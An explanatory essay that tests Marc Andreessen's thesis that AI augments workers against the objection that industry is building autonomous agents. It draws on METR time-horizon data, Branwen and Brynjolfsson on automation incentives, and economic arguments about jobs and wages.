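# Marc Andreessen's claim that AI augments people, and the objection from autonomous agents

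## What Andreessen claimed

In June 2023 the American investor Marc Andreessen published an essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*. He argued that artificial intelligence is a technology people own and control, and that it will make its users more capable. Others have since shortened his position to the claim that AI will augment people, not replace them. The main objection is that Andreessen assumes a person stays in charge of the work, while AI companies are building systems that act with little human direction. The dispute bears on whether people will keep their jobs and wages as those systems improve, and whether the systems' owners will be able to control them.

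Andreessen co-created the early web browser Mosaic, which became the foundation of Netscape, and later co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). The firm manages more than $90 billion, according to the podcaster Harry Stebbings in a transcript on Versolexis. On the day the essay came out, Fortune (2023) noted that AI is core to many of the startups Andreessen invests in.

### Tools, agents and four decisions

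A tool is a system that produces an output on request and leaves the next step to a person, such as a chatbot that drafts a letter. An autonomous agent is a system that takes a goal from someone, then chooses and carries out many steps without approval for each one. It might look up the address, write the letter, send it and follow up a week later if no one has replied.

Those two terms describe kinds of system, while augmentation and automation describe how people use a system. Augmentation means that a person still does the job but uses AI to do it better or faster. Automation means that the AI system does work that someone would otherwise have paid a person to do.

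Tools correspond only loosely to augmentation, and agents to automation. A publisher that stops hiring translators and pastes its manuscripts into a translation program has automated their work with a tool. A lawyer who has an agent search ten years of contracts, and then argues the case herself, has used it to augment her own work. The arrival of agents therefore doesn't by itself determine whether AI replaces anyone, though it does change how much of the work a person decides.

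Almost any piece of work involves four decisions: what goal to pursue, what plan to follow, which individual actions to take, and whether to accept the result. Human direction means a person's control over any of these decisions.

A mother planning a family holiday might ask a chatbot which seaside towns are quiet in August, then pick the town, work out the route, and book the train and the flat herself. She has kept all four decisions. If she asks for a full itinerary and follows it, the chatbot has made the plan, though she still does all the booking. With an agent, she can enter the dates, a budget and her card number, and find the tickets in her inbox that evening. She set the goal and can still cancel, but the agent chose the plan and took every action. In the most extreme case, she tells the agent once to keep the family rested and leaves it running. It works out when they need a break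 and where to go, pays, and puts the dates in the calendar, and nobody looks at the bookings before the cancellation deadline passes. She has kept only a goal so vague that the agent in effect decides what it means. The agent never disobeyed her, and she gave up each decision to save time.

### The case for augmentation

In the essay, which a16z published on its website, Andreessen describes AI as a tool. He calls it a computer program that "runs, takes input, processes, and generates output" and is "owned by people and controlled by people, like any other technology".

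His argument that this program will improve most things starts from what he calls the most validated core conclusion of social science. Human intelligence, he writes, improves a very broad range of life outcomes, including job performance, income, creativity, physical health and longevity. He adds that people raised their standard of living by something like 10,000 times over 4,000 years by applying their intelligence to science, medicine, energy and other fields. He argues that AI offers the chance "to profoundly augment human intelligence", and so should further improve everything that intelligence improves, leading to new medicines and ways to deal with climate change, among other results.

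In daily life, this would mean an assistant for everyone. Fortune highlighted two of his examples, an infinitely patient tutor for every child and a "golden age" of creative arts. Scientists, engineers and doctors would each have a collaborator, and so would leaders, from chief executives to athletic coaches. Andreessen thought helping leaders might matter most, because a leader's better decisions affect everyone they lead.

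A lot of this is plausible. If a doctor with a good assistant misses fewer diagnoses, the patients gain, whether the extra intelligence was in the doctor's head or in a computer. The argument is weakest where it moves from intelligence that people have to intelligence that they have access to. Studies of intelligence compare people with one another, and presumably the smarter ones do better partly because they themselves notice things, make choices and act. Someone with an AI assistant gets the same benefit only if they still do those things, or if they collect the gains when the machine does them. Some of the outcomes on Andreessen's list, such as occupational status, are also relative, so not everyone can move up at once.

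One prediction in the essay also fits badly with the picture of AI as an assistant. In a passage against what he regards as censorship of AI output, Andreessen writes that AI is "highly likely to be the control layer for everything in the world". He probably means that people will control this layer, since he worries in the passage about who those people will be. Still, a control layer for everything would make an enormous number of decisions that people now make.

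He came closer to admitting this in October 2023, in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. The manifesto is a series of declarations, most beginning "We believe", and in one group Andreessen says he believes in "Augmented Intelligence" just as much as in artificial intelligence. He writes that intelligent machines augment intelligent humans and so multiply what humans can do, which raises productivity and then wages. The tone is grander than in June. In *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, Meyer (2023) quoted his forecast of an "intelligence takeoff", and Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) quoted his claim that engineers are "literally making sand think".

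Silicon Florist's *a16z releases “Techno-Optimist Manifesto”* (2023) reprints a passage in which Andreessen takes up the complaint that technology removes choice from people's lives "as machines make decisions for us". He admits that this is "undoubtedly true, yet more than offset" by the freedom people gain to create their own lives. So he doesn't believe that people will keep making every decision. He must believe that they can hand over many of them and remain in control overall, as the mother with the tickets in her inbox arguably does.

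### "Built to be a tool"

Owners might not keep control of machines that became smarter than them. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, raised this with Andreessen a few weeks after the essay appeared. He suggested that chimpanzees might once have told each other that humans evolving to be smarter would do no harm, and now they are stuck in zoos.

Andreessen replied, in Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*, that the comparison fails because animals evolved and machine intelligence did not. He described evolution as a long fight that left every living species predisposed to conflict. He said that people make machine intelligence out of code and mathematics, that "it's built to be a tool", and that "it has what we design into it".

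This is a good reply to anyone who assumes machines have animal motives, since intelligence doesn't obviously bring a drive for conquest with it. But people who build agents give them goals deliberately, because a system without goals can't carry out a task such as booking a holiday. The reply therefore supports human control only to the extent that designers know what goals they have given a system and can change them when they get them wrong.

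Andreessen seemed to regard that as ordinary engineering. He told Thompson that engineers build a thing, test it, ask whether they like how it works, and along the way "figure out the containment methods for the risk". In the essay, he treats human control as part of what AI is and says outright that AI doesn't want anything. The position he gave Thompson is more modest, since containment methods can fail and observers can check whether they have.

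### Two predictions

Andreessen predicts that AI will raise employment and wages, and that people will stay in control of it. Either prediction could be true while the other is false, so they need separate evidence. A manufacturer could run a plant with no workers and have perfect control of every machine in it. An office could keep all its staff, on better pay, while the agents they nominally supervise did work that nobody there could check.

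Andreessen's forecast for employment rests only partly on augmentation. He argues that technology makes workers more productive and therefore better paid. But in the same a16z essay he also asks what would happen if machines replaced "literally all existing human labor". Even then he forecasts a boom, with prices falling to almost nothing, demand exploding, and entrepreneurs starting new industries that employ people alongside AI. If AI took over that new work too, the cycle would repeat, spiraling up to "a material utopia". The next month he discussed a similar scenario on the podcast *Bio Eats World*, and Fortune (2023) described the hopeful version as a "laborless paradise".

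Showing that agents can do whole jobs weakens Andreessen's picture of AI as a helpful assistant, but it doesn't refute his forecast of a boom. His essay is less clear about whether the boom would bring jobs. Record job growth and a world without labor would be very different outcomes for people who live on wages. Andreessen complains that people who fear AI offer no testable hypothesis. His own claim that technology "doesn't destroy jobs and never will" is testable, but his talk of utopia would let him count even a jobless future as a success.

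### The thesis in 2026

Three years later, a16z still presents the thesis in similar terms. In its notes to Andreessen and Rogan's *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America* (2026), a May interview with the podcaster Joe Rogan, the firm wrote that Andreessen sees AI less as replacement technology than as "a universal layer of cognitive augmentation". In its notes to Malice and Andreessen's *Marc Andreessen on AI, Technology, and the Future of Humanity* (2026), from June, it wrote that he believes AI will "expand human capability rather than replace it". Its account of Andreessen and Girishankar's *Beyond P(doom)* (2026), an interview for the Washington think tank CSIS, is about wider access to expertise and higher productivity. The sharp contrast between augmenting and replacing comes from the firm's summaries, whereas Andreessen was willing to imagine both in 2023.

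His views also carry more official weight now. CSIS's *Beyond P(doom)* (2026) introduced him as a member of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology.

Andreessen's own words to Rogan are more revealing than the notes. Common Dreams, a progressive news site with no sympathy for him, quoted them at length. AI would give workers a "universal basic superpower", he said, and the programmer of the future would be "overseeing an org chart of bots" that numbered in the thousands. He described programmers who already keep 20 coding agents busy and who work longer hours than ever, because going to sleep would cost them too much output. (His firm has a direct interest in such agents: a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026) lists his post on its investment in Cognition, which makes them.)

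This still counts as augmentation, since the programmer has the job and gets far more done. But the agents do much more than a program that takes an input and returns an output. The programmer sets the goal and accepts or rejects the result, while the agents handle most of the planning and individual actions. With thousands of bots at work, one person could probably examine only a small sample of their output, so even accepting the result might become a formality.

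Andreessen then gave Rogan an example in which AI does replace someone. A client hires a designer to animate a screen display. The designer spends two weeks on it and another week changing the colors, and gets angry when the client decides the old version was better. Andreessen said a bot would cheerfully try 12 more times, "never gets drunk, never gets sick, never gets high", and "never files HR complaints". He told the story from the client's side. The client gains the superpower but the designer loses the commission, so whether the bot augments or automates depends on whose job one is asking about.

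He still expects AI to create jobs. In April 2026, Common Dreams reported, he called stories of AI job loss "all fake" and predicted a "massive jobs boom". In January he had given a different reason for optimism. In *Marc Andreessen* (2026), an interview with the podcaster Lenny Rachitsky, he said that AI and robots are arriving just as population growth declines, so that "the remaining human workers are going to be at a premium". This argument describes automation, with machines doing work that there won't be enough people to do. Few workers would mind that kind of automation if the labor shortage he expects occurs.

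By the autumn, Andreessen's firm was itself writing about "agentic automation". In October, Ben Horowitz, the firm's other founder, and Michael McGuiness wrote in *Databricks & the Future of the Firm* (2026) that two breakthroughs are about to change what people do at work all day. The first is that employees will be able to act on problems without waiting for information and authority to pass through layers of management. The second is agentic automation, which they explain as "describe a task that we currently do, and automate it".

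## The objection that the industry is building agents

Most people who object to Andreessen's thesis accept that AI can make its users more capable. They doubt that the companies buying AI will go on wanting a person in charge of it. Laid out step by step, the objection runs like this:

1. The augmentation thesis describes AI that a person directs.
2. Companies that buy AI can often work faster and more cheaply if they take that person out of some or all of the decisions.
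3. Developers and investors are therefore building agents, which need less direction.
4. So augmentation is one possible use of AI, and nobody can assume it will be the main one.

No single author seems to have made this whole argument against Andreessen. Ben Thompson put part of it to him in 2023 with the chimpanzee example, and other critics that year disputed his claim that AI doesn't want anything. But they were mainly asking whether people could control a smarter machine, not whether a business would bother to direct one. The general argument about business incentives comes from writers who weren't addressing Andreessen. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, in the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, briefly argues that AI labs are trying to make their systems agentic because it makes business sense and users want it. Two older essays explain why that might be so.

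### Why agents might beat tools

In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that advanced AI could work like Google Maps. The program scores the possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. Karnofsky thought such AI could be extraordinarily useful and far safer than an agent. The essayist Gwern Branwen disagreed in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), arguing that agents would beat tools commercially and also become more intelligent.

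The commercial argument rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much faster a process becomes when one of its steps speeds up. If a person accounts for a fraction *h* of the total time, no improvement to the machine can make the process more than 1/*h* times faster. Branwen's example is a trading program in which human oversight causes half the delay in each decision. Better software could at most double the program's speed, and a rival with no overseer would be faster.

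The pressure to remove the person therefore grows as the AI improves. Suppose an insurance claim takes nine hours to investigate and one hour for a manager to check. Dropping the check saves a tenth of the time, which is hardly worth the risk. If an agent cuts the investigation to six minutes, the check takes up almost all of the total time, and dropping it makes processing each claim 11 times faster.

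Branwen found that something like this had happened in "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of a program. Grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players left most of the game to the program and picked among its suggestions. Branwen writes that from around 2007, players increasingly won because the human on the other side made a mistake, sometimes as trivial as a misclick, and that people now mostly prepare the openings. Chess suits the argument unusually well, though, because everyone agrees on what counts as winning. When a manager has to decide what a fair settlement would be, that judgment is a useful part of the work.

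The argument about intelligence starts from the fact that an agent can do anything a tool can, since it can answer a question and take no other action. An agent can also choose which data to gather and how long to spend on a problem. Branwen compares this to experiments that adapt as results come in, which can often stop after a fraction of the trials a fixed design would need.

This half of the essay looks stronger now. For some years it seemed the weaker half, because language models gained much of their ability just from predicting stored text. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, attributes gains in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and learns from a score. The method is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow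 to confirm, so the advantage Branwen predicted is clearest in work a computer can score.

Branwen accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters could slow or even stop the adoption of agents in some fields, but says "the pressure will always be there".

### Why firms might automate too much

The economist Erik Brynjolfsson agrees with much of what Andreessen says. In *The Turing Trap* (2022), he wrote that augmentation has been far more important than automation for most of the past two centuries, and that it ultimately creates more value. He asks readers to imagine that the mythical inventor Daedalus had automated all the work done in ancient Greece. The Greeks would have had plenty of leisure and nearly free clay pots, but nothing close to modern health or living standards, because most of the value created since then came from new goods and services.

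He nevertheless thinks that firms have too much incentive to automate. Labor is the biggest cost in almost every company's budget. A manager can swap a machine into an existing task without redesigning the business, and can easily test whether the swap worked. Finding customers for a new kind of product is harder. Many investors also like companies that can grow without hiring. Researchers have their own reason to imitate people, since a human doing a task proves that the task is possible.

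American tax law adds to this. In 2021 the top federal rate was 37% on wages and 20% on long-term capital gains. Brynjolfsson compares two ventures that each use AI to make $1 billion in profit, one with a thousand employees and one with none. They may owe the same corporate tax, but the government collects no payroll tax or workers' income tax from the venture without employees.

Brynjolfsson and Branwen therefore disagree about how much anyone could change the outcome. Brynjolfsson thinks the future is "not preordained" and that fairer taxes on labor would move some firms toward augmentation. Such taxes would do little for Branwen's trading firm, which loses to faster rivals at any plausible tax rate. Both are probably right about different industries, depending on how much speed matters and how easily someone can check the work.

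Brynjolfsson also warns that automating a whole job is "often brutally difficult". AI may read mammograms better than a radiologist, but he counts 26 other tasks in the job, including comforting a worried patient. In a 2018 study of 950 occupations, he and two colleagues found none in which machine learning could do every task. That result predates today's agents and is weak evidence of what they can do, but the point that a job consists of many different tasks is less dated.

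### What companies are building

The incentives seem to be having the predicted effect. OpenAI's 2018 charter defined the technology the company hoped to build as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". By late 2026, such ambitions had led to products for ordinary offices. *Databricks' new Genie tool is the latest sign* (Oreskovic, 2026) describes a tool from the data company Databricks that runs in the background and shadows the user's workday. It presents the tool as part of an industry-wide push for knowledge workers, in which Anthropic is also taking part.

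Some of the best evidence comes from Andreessen himself. In *Investing in Cognition*, Andreessen (2026) explained in September why his firm had backed Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. He wrote that the share of Cognition's own production code written by Devin had risen from 13% to more than 90% in a year, and that engineers at Mercedes-Benz had used Devin to migrate old code in eight days, a job that would have taken eight months. These figures come from an investor in the company, so they may well show Devin at its best.

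Andreessen's explanation of why this matters is very similar to Branwen's. He writes that software has so far spread "at the speed of human hands" and is about to spread "at the speed of compute", because Devin removes the human bottleneck. He calls the result "the automation of software itself", but he expects it to increase demand for engineers, each of whom will act as the chief technology officer of "a fleet of agents", directing it only at the top level.

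Bessemer, another investor in Cognition, draws the contrast more sharply in *Devin's next commit*, which describes the previous three years of AI as mainly about assistance and Devin as "self-driving software". Devin takes a written specification, then plans, writes and tests code for minutes or hours before returning it for review. The customer hands over a whole ticket, the unit in which software teams assign work.

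Andreessen's colleagues expect the same shift well beyond programming. *Big Ideas 2026 The Enterprise Orchestration Layer* (Amble, Strange and colleagues, 2025) forecasts a move from AI copilots to teams of agents that plan and execute work across a company. a16z's *Avoiding Death on the Yellow Brick Road* discusses the advantage a startup gains by running its agents through a hundred legal redlines, a thousand rounds of insurance underwriting or ten thousand sales campaigns. Companies now pay lawyers, underwriters and salespeople to do this work. Andreessen also expects agents to become customers. In a remark that a16z posted online, he said it was obvious that they "are going to need money".

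Horowitz and McGuiness report that three years ago every interaction at Databricks, which a16z has also funded, involved a human, while agents now send more queries than people do and launch more than 17 million databases a day. They suggest that if agents outnumber people at a firm by a thousand to one, everyone might become a manager. They think front-line workers would regain responsibility that professional managers took from them in the 20th century. That would be an attractive kind of augmentation, but only for the front-line workers who remain.

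### How long a task agents can finish

None of this would matter much if agents couldn't do the work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, produces the best-known measure of what they can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Its staff assemble tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with results that a computer can check, and pay skilled professionals to attempt most of them. The time the professionals take stands for the difficulty of the task. METR then runs each agent six times on every task and fits a curve to the results, roughly of this form:

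P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b log t))

Here *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, and METR fits *a* and *b* to the agent's record. The agent's 50% time horizon is the value of *t* at which it has a 50% chance of success.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which introduced the measure in 2025, gave a horizon of about 110 minutes for leading models such as OpenAI's o3. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 by March 2026. The true figure could have been anywhere from 5 to 66 hours, because METR had too few long tasks to tell strong models apart.

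METR's update of November 20, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of tasks AI can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

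An agent with a one-week horizon may still be unable to replace an employee for a week. METR compares its agents to a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project, and notes that most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. The trend in horizons is more reliable than any single estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changes very little under different assumptions, while plausible errors in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way.

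The November update also tested judgment, and the models did worse. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

An agent can produce far more than its supervisor could read when a computer can check the work, as in the migration at Mercedes-Benz. Suppose an agent translates 500,000 lines of code from one programming language to another in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. Working ten hours a day, the engineer would have to read more than a line every second to review it all. Automated tests would have to do most of the checking. Translation suits this approach because the old program shows what the new one should do.

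### Is setting the goal enough?

A defender of Andreessen can reply that the engineer is in charge throughout. People still decide to translate the code and judge whether the result is good enough to use. Setting the goal and accepting the result are two of the four decisions that make up human direction, and arguably the two that matter most. Similarly, a homeowner who hires a builder still owns the house and chose to have it built, even though she doesn't lay the bricks.

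There's some evidence that people still have to do more than this, even at the most advanced companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data from OpenAI and Google to compare benchmarks with real work inside the two companies. Naam's METR-style estimates of the longest tasks the models could handle at an 80% success rate were 33 times what OpenAI found in practice and 41 times what Google found.

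Those figures measure task length, not how often a person stepped in. But if agents can reliably finish only much shorter tasks in real work than on benchmarks, someone presumably still has to divide up larger jobs and handle failures. That counts against the idea that agents have already made human direction a formality.

The reply works better for control than for jobs. If robots built the house, the homeowner would still direct the work in the same sense, but the builder would have lost the contract. Almost all automation leaves somebody, usually the customer or the boss, to set the goal and accept the result. To defend augmentation, Andreessen needs to show that the people who used to plan the work and carry out each step will keep jobs too, perhaps as managers of agents. If Branwen is right about bottlenecks, their employers will keep looking for ways to need fewer of those managers.

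### A weak conclusion and a strong one

The objection is sound if it concludes only that nobody can take augmentation for granted. That conclusion requires that some buyers gain by removing people from decisions, and that some companies sell them the tools to do so. Andreessen's own firm, a16z, provides much of the evidence for both, and it accepts part of the conclusion. Its *The AI Job Apocalypse Is a Complete Fantasy* says that AI will "absolutely eliminate some tasks and compress some roles", though it predicts that demand for labor will rise overall.

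The incentive to build agents that can do whole jobs doesn't establish the much stronger conclusion, which some people draw, that AI will replace workers generally. Companies may not succeed in building such agents, and the latest tests suggest that they haven't yet. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of employees. METR (2026) judged it unlikely, though with some uncertainty, that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research. Such findings could soon be out of date, because horizons are doubling every few months. Andreessen expects the world to change more slowly than the models. In its notes to an April interview, a16z says that both utopians and doomers are too optimistic about the pace of change because of "the messy reality of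 8 billion people".

However, employers could cut jobs before an agent can do a whole job. If agents take over most of the tasks in a department of five, one person might be able to handle the rest. Whether the other four lose their jobs depends on how much more of the department's work customers want once it's cheaper, and the objection has no premise about that.

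## Do jobs and wages hold up when agents can do whole jobs?

Andreessen's forecast doesn't require that department of five to keep all its staff. In his 2023 essay for a16z, he argues that even when machines replace workers, the money customers save creates new jobs. His reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. Technology lets a business produce more with fewer inputs.
2. Prices fall.
3. Customers have money left over and spend it on other things.
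4. The extra demand leads to new products and new industries.
5. Those industries hire the people whom machines replaced.

Andreessen thinks wages rise too, because pay follows a worker's marginal productivity, the extra output a business gets by employing that person. A worker with better technology produces more, so her employer has to raise her pay or lose her to a rival that pays more.

Andreessen says people who expect mass unemployment commit the lump-of-labor fallacy, the mistaken belief that an economy has a fixed amount of work, so any work machines do leaves less for people. He quotes the economist Milton Friedman's remark that human wants and needs are endless.

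The historical evidence mostly supports Andreessen, and his a16z colleague David George collected examples of it in May 2026. About a third of American workers farmed in the early 20th century and about 2% did by 2017, yet farm output almost tripled and the workers found other jobs. After the spreadsheet arrived, the number of bookkeepers in the country fell by about 1 million, while the number of financial analysts rose by about 1.5 million.

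George's example of travel agents, which he takes from the economist Ernie Tedeschi, is more mixed. Travel agencies' payrolls are about half what they were in 2000, but their average weekly earnings rose from 87% of the overall average to 99% by 2025. George credits technology with making the remaining agents more productive. That may be right, but the average would also have risen if the worst-paid agents had left, even if nobody else got a raise.

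### Endless demand, and who meets it

One can doubt Andreessen's conclusion without committing the fallacy. Even if Friedman is right that demand grows forever, new demand creates jobs only if businesses need people to meet it. A tractor could plow a field but couldn't run a shop or nurse a patient, so when farmhands left the land, growing industries had work that only people could do. An agent that can keep a company's books may also be able to do much of the work in whatever industry the company's customers spend their savings on.

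George's a16z essay misses this version of the worry. He writes that the apocalypse story works only if human wants and ideas "suddenly freeze at the exact moment intelligence gets cheap". But even if wants keep growing, agents could do the extra work. Andreessen also simply assumed, in his scenario of total replacement, that the new industries would hire people as well as AI.

His argument about wages has a similar gap. If agents at a support desk answered 10,000 calls a day and one employee handled the few they couldn't, output per employee would be enormous. But if a second employee would add only $8 an hour in value, the company wouldn't pay more than $8 an hour for one, and if plenty of people could do the first employee's job, she wouldn't be in a strong position to bargain either. Andreessen relies on a rival employer to bid her pay up, but the rival can buy agents too.

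This means that endless demand isn't enough to support Andreessen's claim, though it doesn't prove that people will run out of work. He also needs a reason why people would get a share of the new jobs. People might remain necessary for part of each job, or agents might be too scarce to do everything.

### When the work still needs a person

The case where people remain necessary is the easier one to work out. Take an industry in which labor is the only cost, and suppose AI makes each worker *A* times as productive. If wages stay the same and competition passes the savings on, the price falls to 1/*A* of what it was. How much more customers buy depends on the price elasticity of demand, *e*, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. If *e* is constant, sales grow by a factor of *A*^*e*. Each unit now takes 1/*A* as much labor, so:

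employment after / employment before = *A*^*e* / *A* = *A*^(*e* − 1)

Say workers become ten times as productive. With an elasticity of 0.5, sales only about triple, and the industry keeps 32% of its jobs. With an elasticity of 1, sales rise tenfold and employment doesn't change. With an elasticity of 1.5, sales rise about 32 times and the industry needs 3.2 times as many workers.

The same technology can triple employment in one industry and cut it by two-thirds in another. Demand can also become less elastic as people get enough of something. George concedes in a footnote that a household might buy a second car but probably doesn't need a third. He thinks it's absurd to suppose that demand for thinking is close to that point.

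The formula leaves out costs other than labor. If labor makes up half the cost, a tenfold gain in labor productivity cuts the price by only 45%, and even with an elasticity of 1.5, employment falls to about a quarter of its old level. The cost of AI also limits the price cut, and a company with few competitors may keep the savings as profit. But the formula ignores the jobs that customers' savings create in other industries, which are a large part of Andreessen's argument.

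It also assumes that every unit of output takes some human labor. Once an agent does the whole job, employment in that job is zero no matter how much customers buy.

GitHub, which hosts much of the world's code, offers a good example of work that still needs people but takes much less human labor. In 2026 it replaced the software that runs its Copilot agent with more than 800,000 lines of code in the programming language Rust. According to *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026), this took about 14.5 weeks, and coding agents wrote most of the new program. GitHub promoted it as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents", although the engineer's teammates reviewed the code and built the parts that connect it to other software.

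*The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that the engineer, Stephen Toub, estimated the work took about $120,000 in AI use and roughly three weeks of his own time. He estimated that before agents it would have taken a whole team a year or two. The figures come from a company that sells Copilot, but even if they're off by a factor of two or three, the saving is very large.

The project augmented Toub and replaced most of the labor of the team that would once have done the rewrite. No such team had been assembled, so nobody on it lost a job. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) describes a rewrite of this size in its summary as one that "wasn't affordable before agents". As Andreessen predicts, the price fell and GitHub bought something it would otherwise have gone without.

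Whether programmers as a group gain depends on how many more such projects companies want. If a rewrite used to take six engineers 18 months and now takes one person-year, including the reviewers' time, companies would have to commission nine times as many rewrites to keep the same number of engineers busy. Engineer's Codex reports that Shopify, X and Discord have all begun or finished big rewrites, and argues that the small fixes every company puts off are now worth doing. Demand is clearly growing, but it's much harder to tell whether it's growing ninefold.

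### When agents can do everything

The best defense of human jobs applies even if agents become better than people at all work. The economics writer Noah Smith makes it in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, a Noahpinion post that he reposted with clarifications in 2026. It rests on comparative advantage, the principle that work goes to whoever gives up least by doing it, even if another could do it better. Smith's example is a venture capitalist named Marc who types faster than his secretary but employs the secretary anyway, because every hour he spent typing would take an hour away from making deals.

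AI has no shortage of hours in Marc's sense, but it needs computing power, which is limited at any moment. If an hour of computing can either do four hours of bookkeeping or earn $100 in another use, such as designing drugs, a company that uses it for bookkeeping gives up $100 for four hours of work, or $25 an hour. A human bookkeeper who is just as good per hour can therefore charge anything less than $25 an hour and still be cheaper.

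If the value of the best other use of that computing falls to $20, the most she can charge drops to $5, even though she's as good at her job as ever. Comparative advantage still gives her something useful to do, but it doesn't ensure that she can live on the pay. If the minimum wage is above $5, she may not have a job.

Smith disagrees with people who say computing will become too cheap for this to matter. He argues that more AI makes society richer, so it spends more, which raises the value of AI's best uses. He's right that no amount of computing makes the principle false. But the bookkeeper's pay depends on whether demand for agents' work grows as fast as the supply of agents, and the principle doesn't determine that.

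*AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, November 2026) estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. An average unit of computing could therefore run about 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier. If bookkeeping agents improved at that rate, an hour of computing would do about seven hours of bookkeeping instead of four. That hour's best other use would then have to earn about $177 to keep the ceiling on the bookkeeper's wage at $25 an hour. If it still earned $100, the ceiling would fall to about $14.

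Sevilla's *Is a compute crunch coming?* found that demand for tokens, the units of text that AI models process, appears to be growing much faster than supply. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the value of the coding agents that OpenAI's researchers use has recently been doubling roughly every month. So for now, computing is scarce in the way Smith's argument requires.

That could change within a couple of years. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that the best agents running on projected chips could supply as many working hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers.

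Li and Bye also calculated that if a fifth of this computing served paying customers at today's prices, AI companies would take in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. On the current trend, revenue would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. For customers to buy all that capacity for $1 trillion, prices would have to fall to between a fifth and two-fifths of today's. That would lower the bookkeeper's ceiling from $25 to about $5 to $10. Li and Bye don't predict such a glut, but they call demand the key uncertainty.

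Smith himself says only that good jobs for everyone are possible. On Noahpinion, he explains that his argument holds only if something limits AI without also limiting people. Chips are such a limit, but energy and land aren't, because people need them too. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but their numbers collapsed once the land and labor used to keep them became more valuable for other purposes. Smith therefore wants laws to stop data centers from using too much of the resources people need. He also worries about the transition. If AI took over medicine for ten years and then moved to more valuable work, medical schools would have closed by the time people needed human doctors again.

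He also points to a model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh. In his summary, skilled workers move into a shrinking set of tasks that AI can't do, and they can charge a lot for those tasks because the machines' work depends on them. When AI can do the last of these tasks, wages fall suddenly, though not to zero. If this model is roughly right, good wages for skilled workers today are poor evidence of what will happen once agents can do everything.

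### How quickly jobs change

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, doubts that any such moment is coming soon. He told a major machine learning conference in July 2026 that no milestone in a company's lab will suddenly put everyone out of work (Narayanan, 2026, *What will be left for us to work on?*). He and Sayash Kapoor think of AI as a "normal technology", like electricity. They expect it to transform the economy on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, but only as people find uses for it and organizations adapt. Narayanan expects the jobs of the future to be radically different, and thinks people should build skills that complement AI, including judgment and taste.

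Electricity spread slowly through American factories. According to George's a16z essay, only 5% of them powered their machines with it at the start of the 20th century, and it didn't supply almost 80% of manufacturing power until 1930. Factory owners had to reorganize their buildings and workflows around individual motors. If agents take 30 years to spread, many of the workers they'd replace will have retired by then, and the rest will have had time to train for something else.

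Agents may well spread faster than motors did, because they can often use the software a company already has. Narayanan also makes an exception for a sharp break such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Slow adoption gives people time, but agents could still end up doing the new work. Even so, an extra 20 years matters a great deal to anyone choosing a career now.

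### What the labor market shows so far

In his a16z essay, George quotes several recent studies, including some results that don't suit him. Census Bureau researchers asked firms that use AI whether it had changed their headcount. Only about 5% reported any effect, with 2.3% reporting an increase and 2.0% a decrease. When firms are weighted by size, 3.7% reported an increase and 2.4% a decrease. In surveys published by the Atlanta Fed, more than 90% of firms on average estimated that AI had had no impact over the past three years, though George notes that firms lean toward expecting job losses in the future.

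A National Bureau of Economic Research paper based on corporate executives' accounts found no meaningful change in total employment. The paper also found that routine clerical work seemed more exposed to replacement by AI, while executives more often described AI as complementing analytical, technical and managerial work. In April 2026, the Yale Budget Lab, which tracks the whole labor market, described "stability, not major disruption at an economy-wide level".

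These results are strong evidence that AI hadn't caused mass unemployment by the spring of 2026. They don't reveal much about agents that can do whole jobs, because companies used weaker systems for most of the period. The Census percentages are also shares of firms rather than jobs, so a firm that cut 500 people counts no more than a firm of the same size that hired two. Asking businesses about their own headcount also misses freelance designers whose clients now use a bot, and firms that closed because their customers switched to bots.

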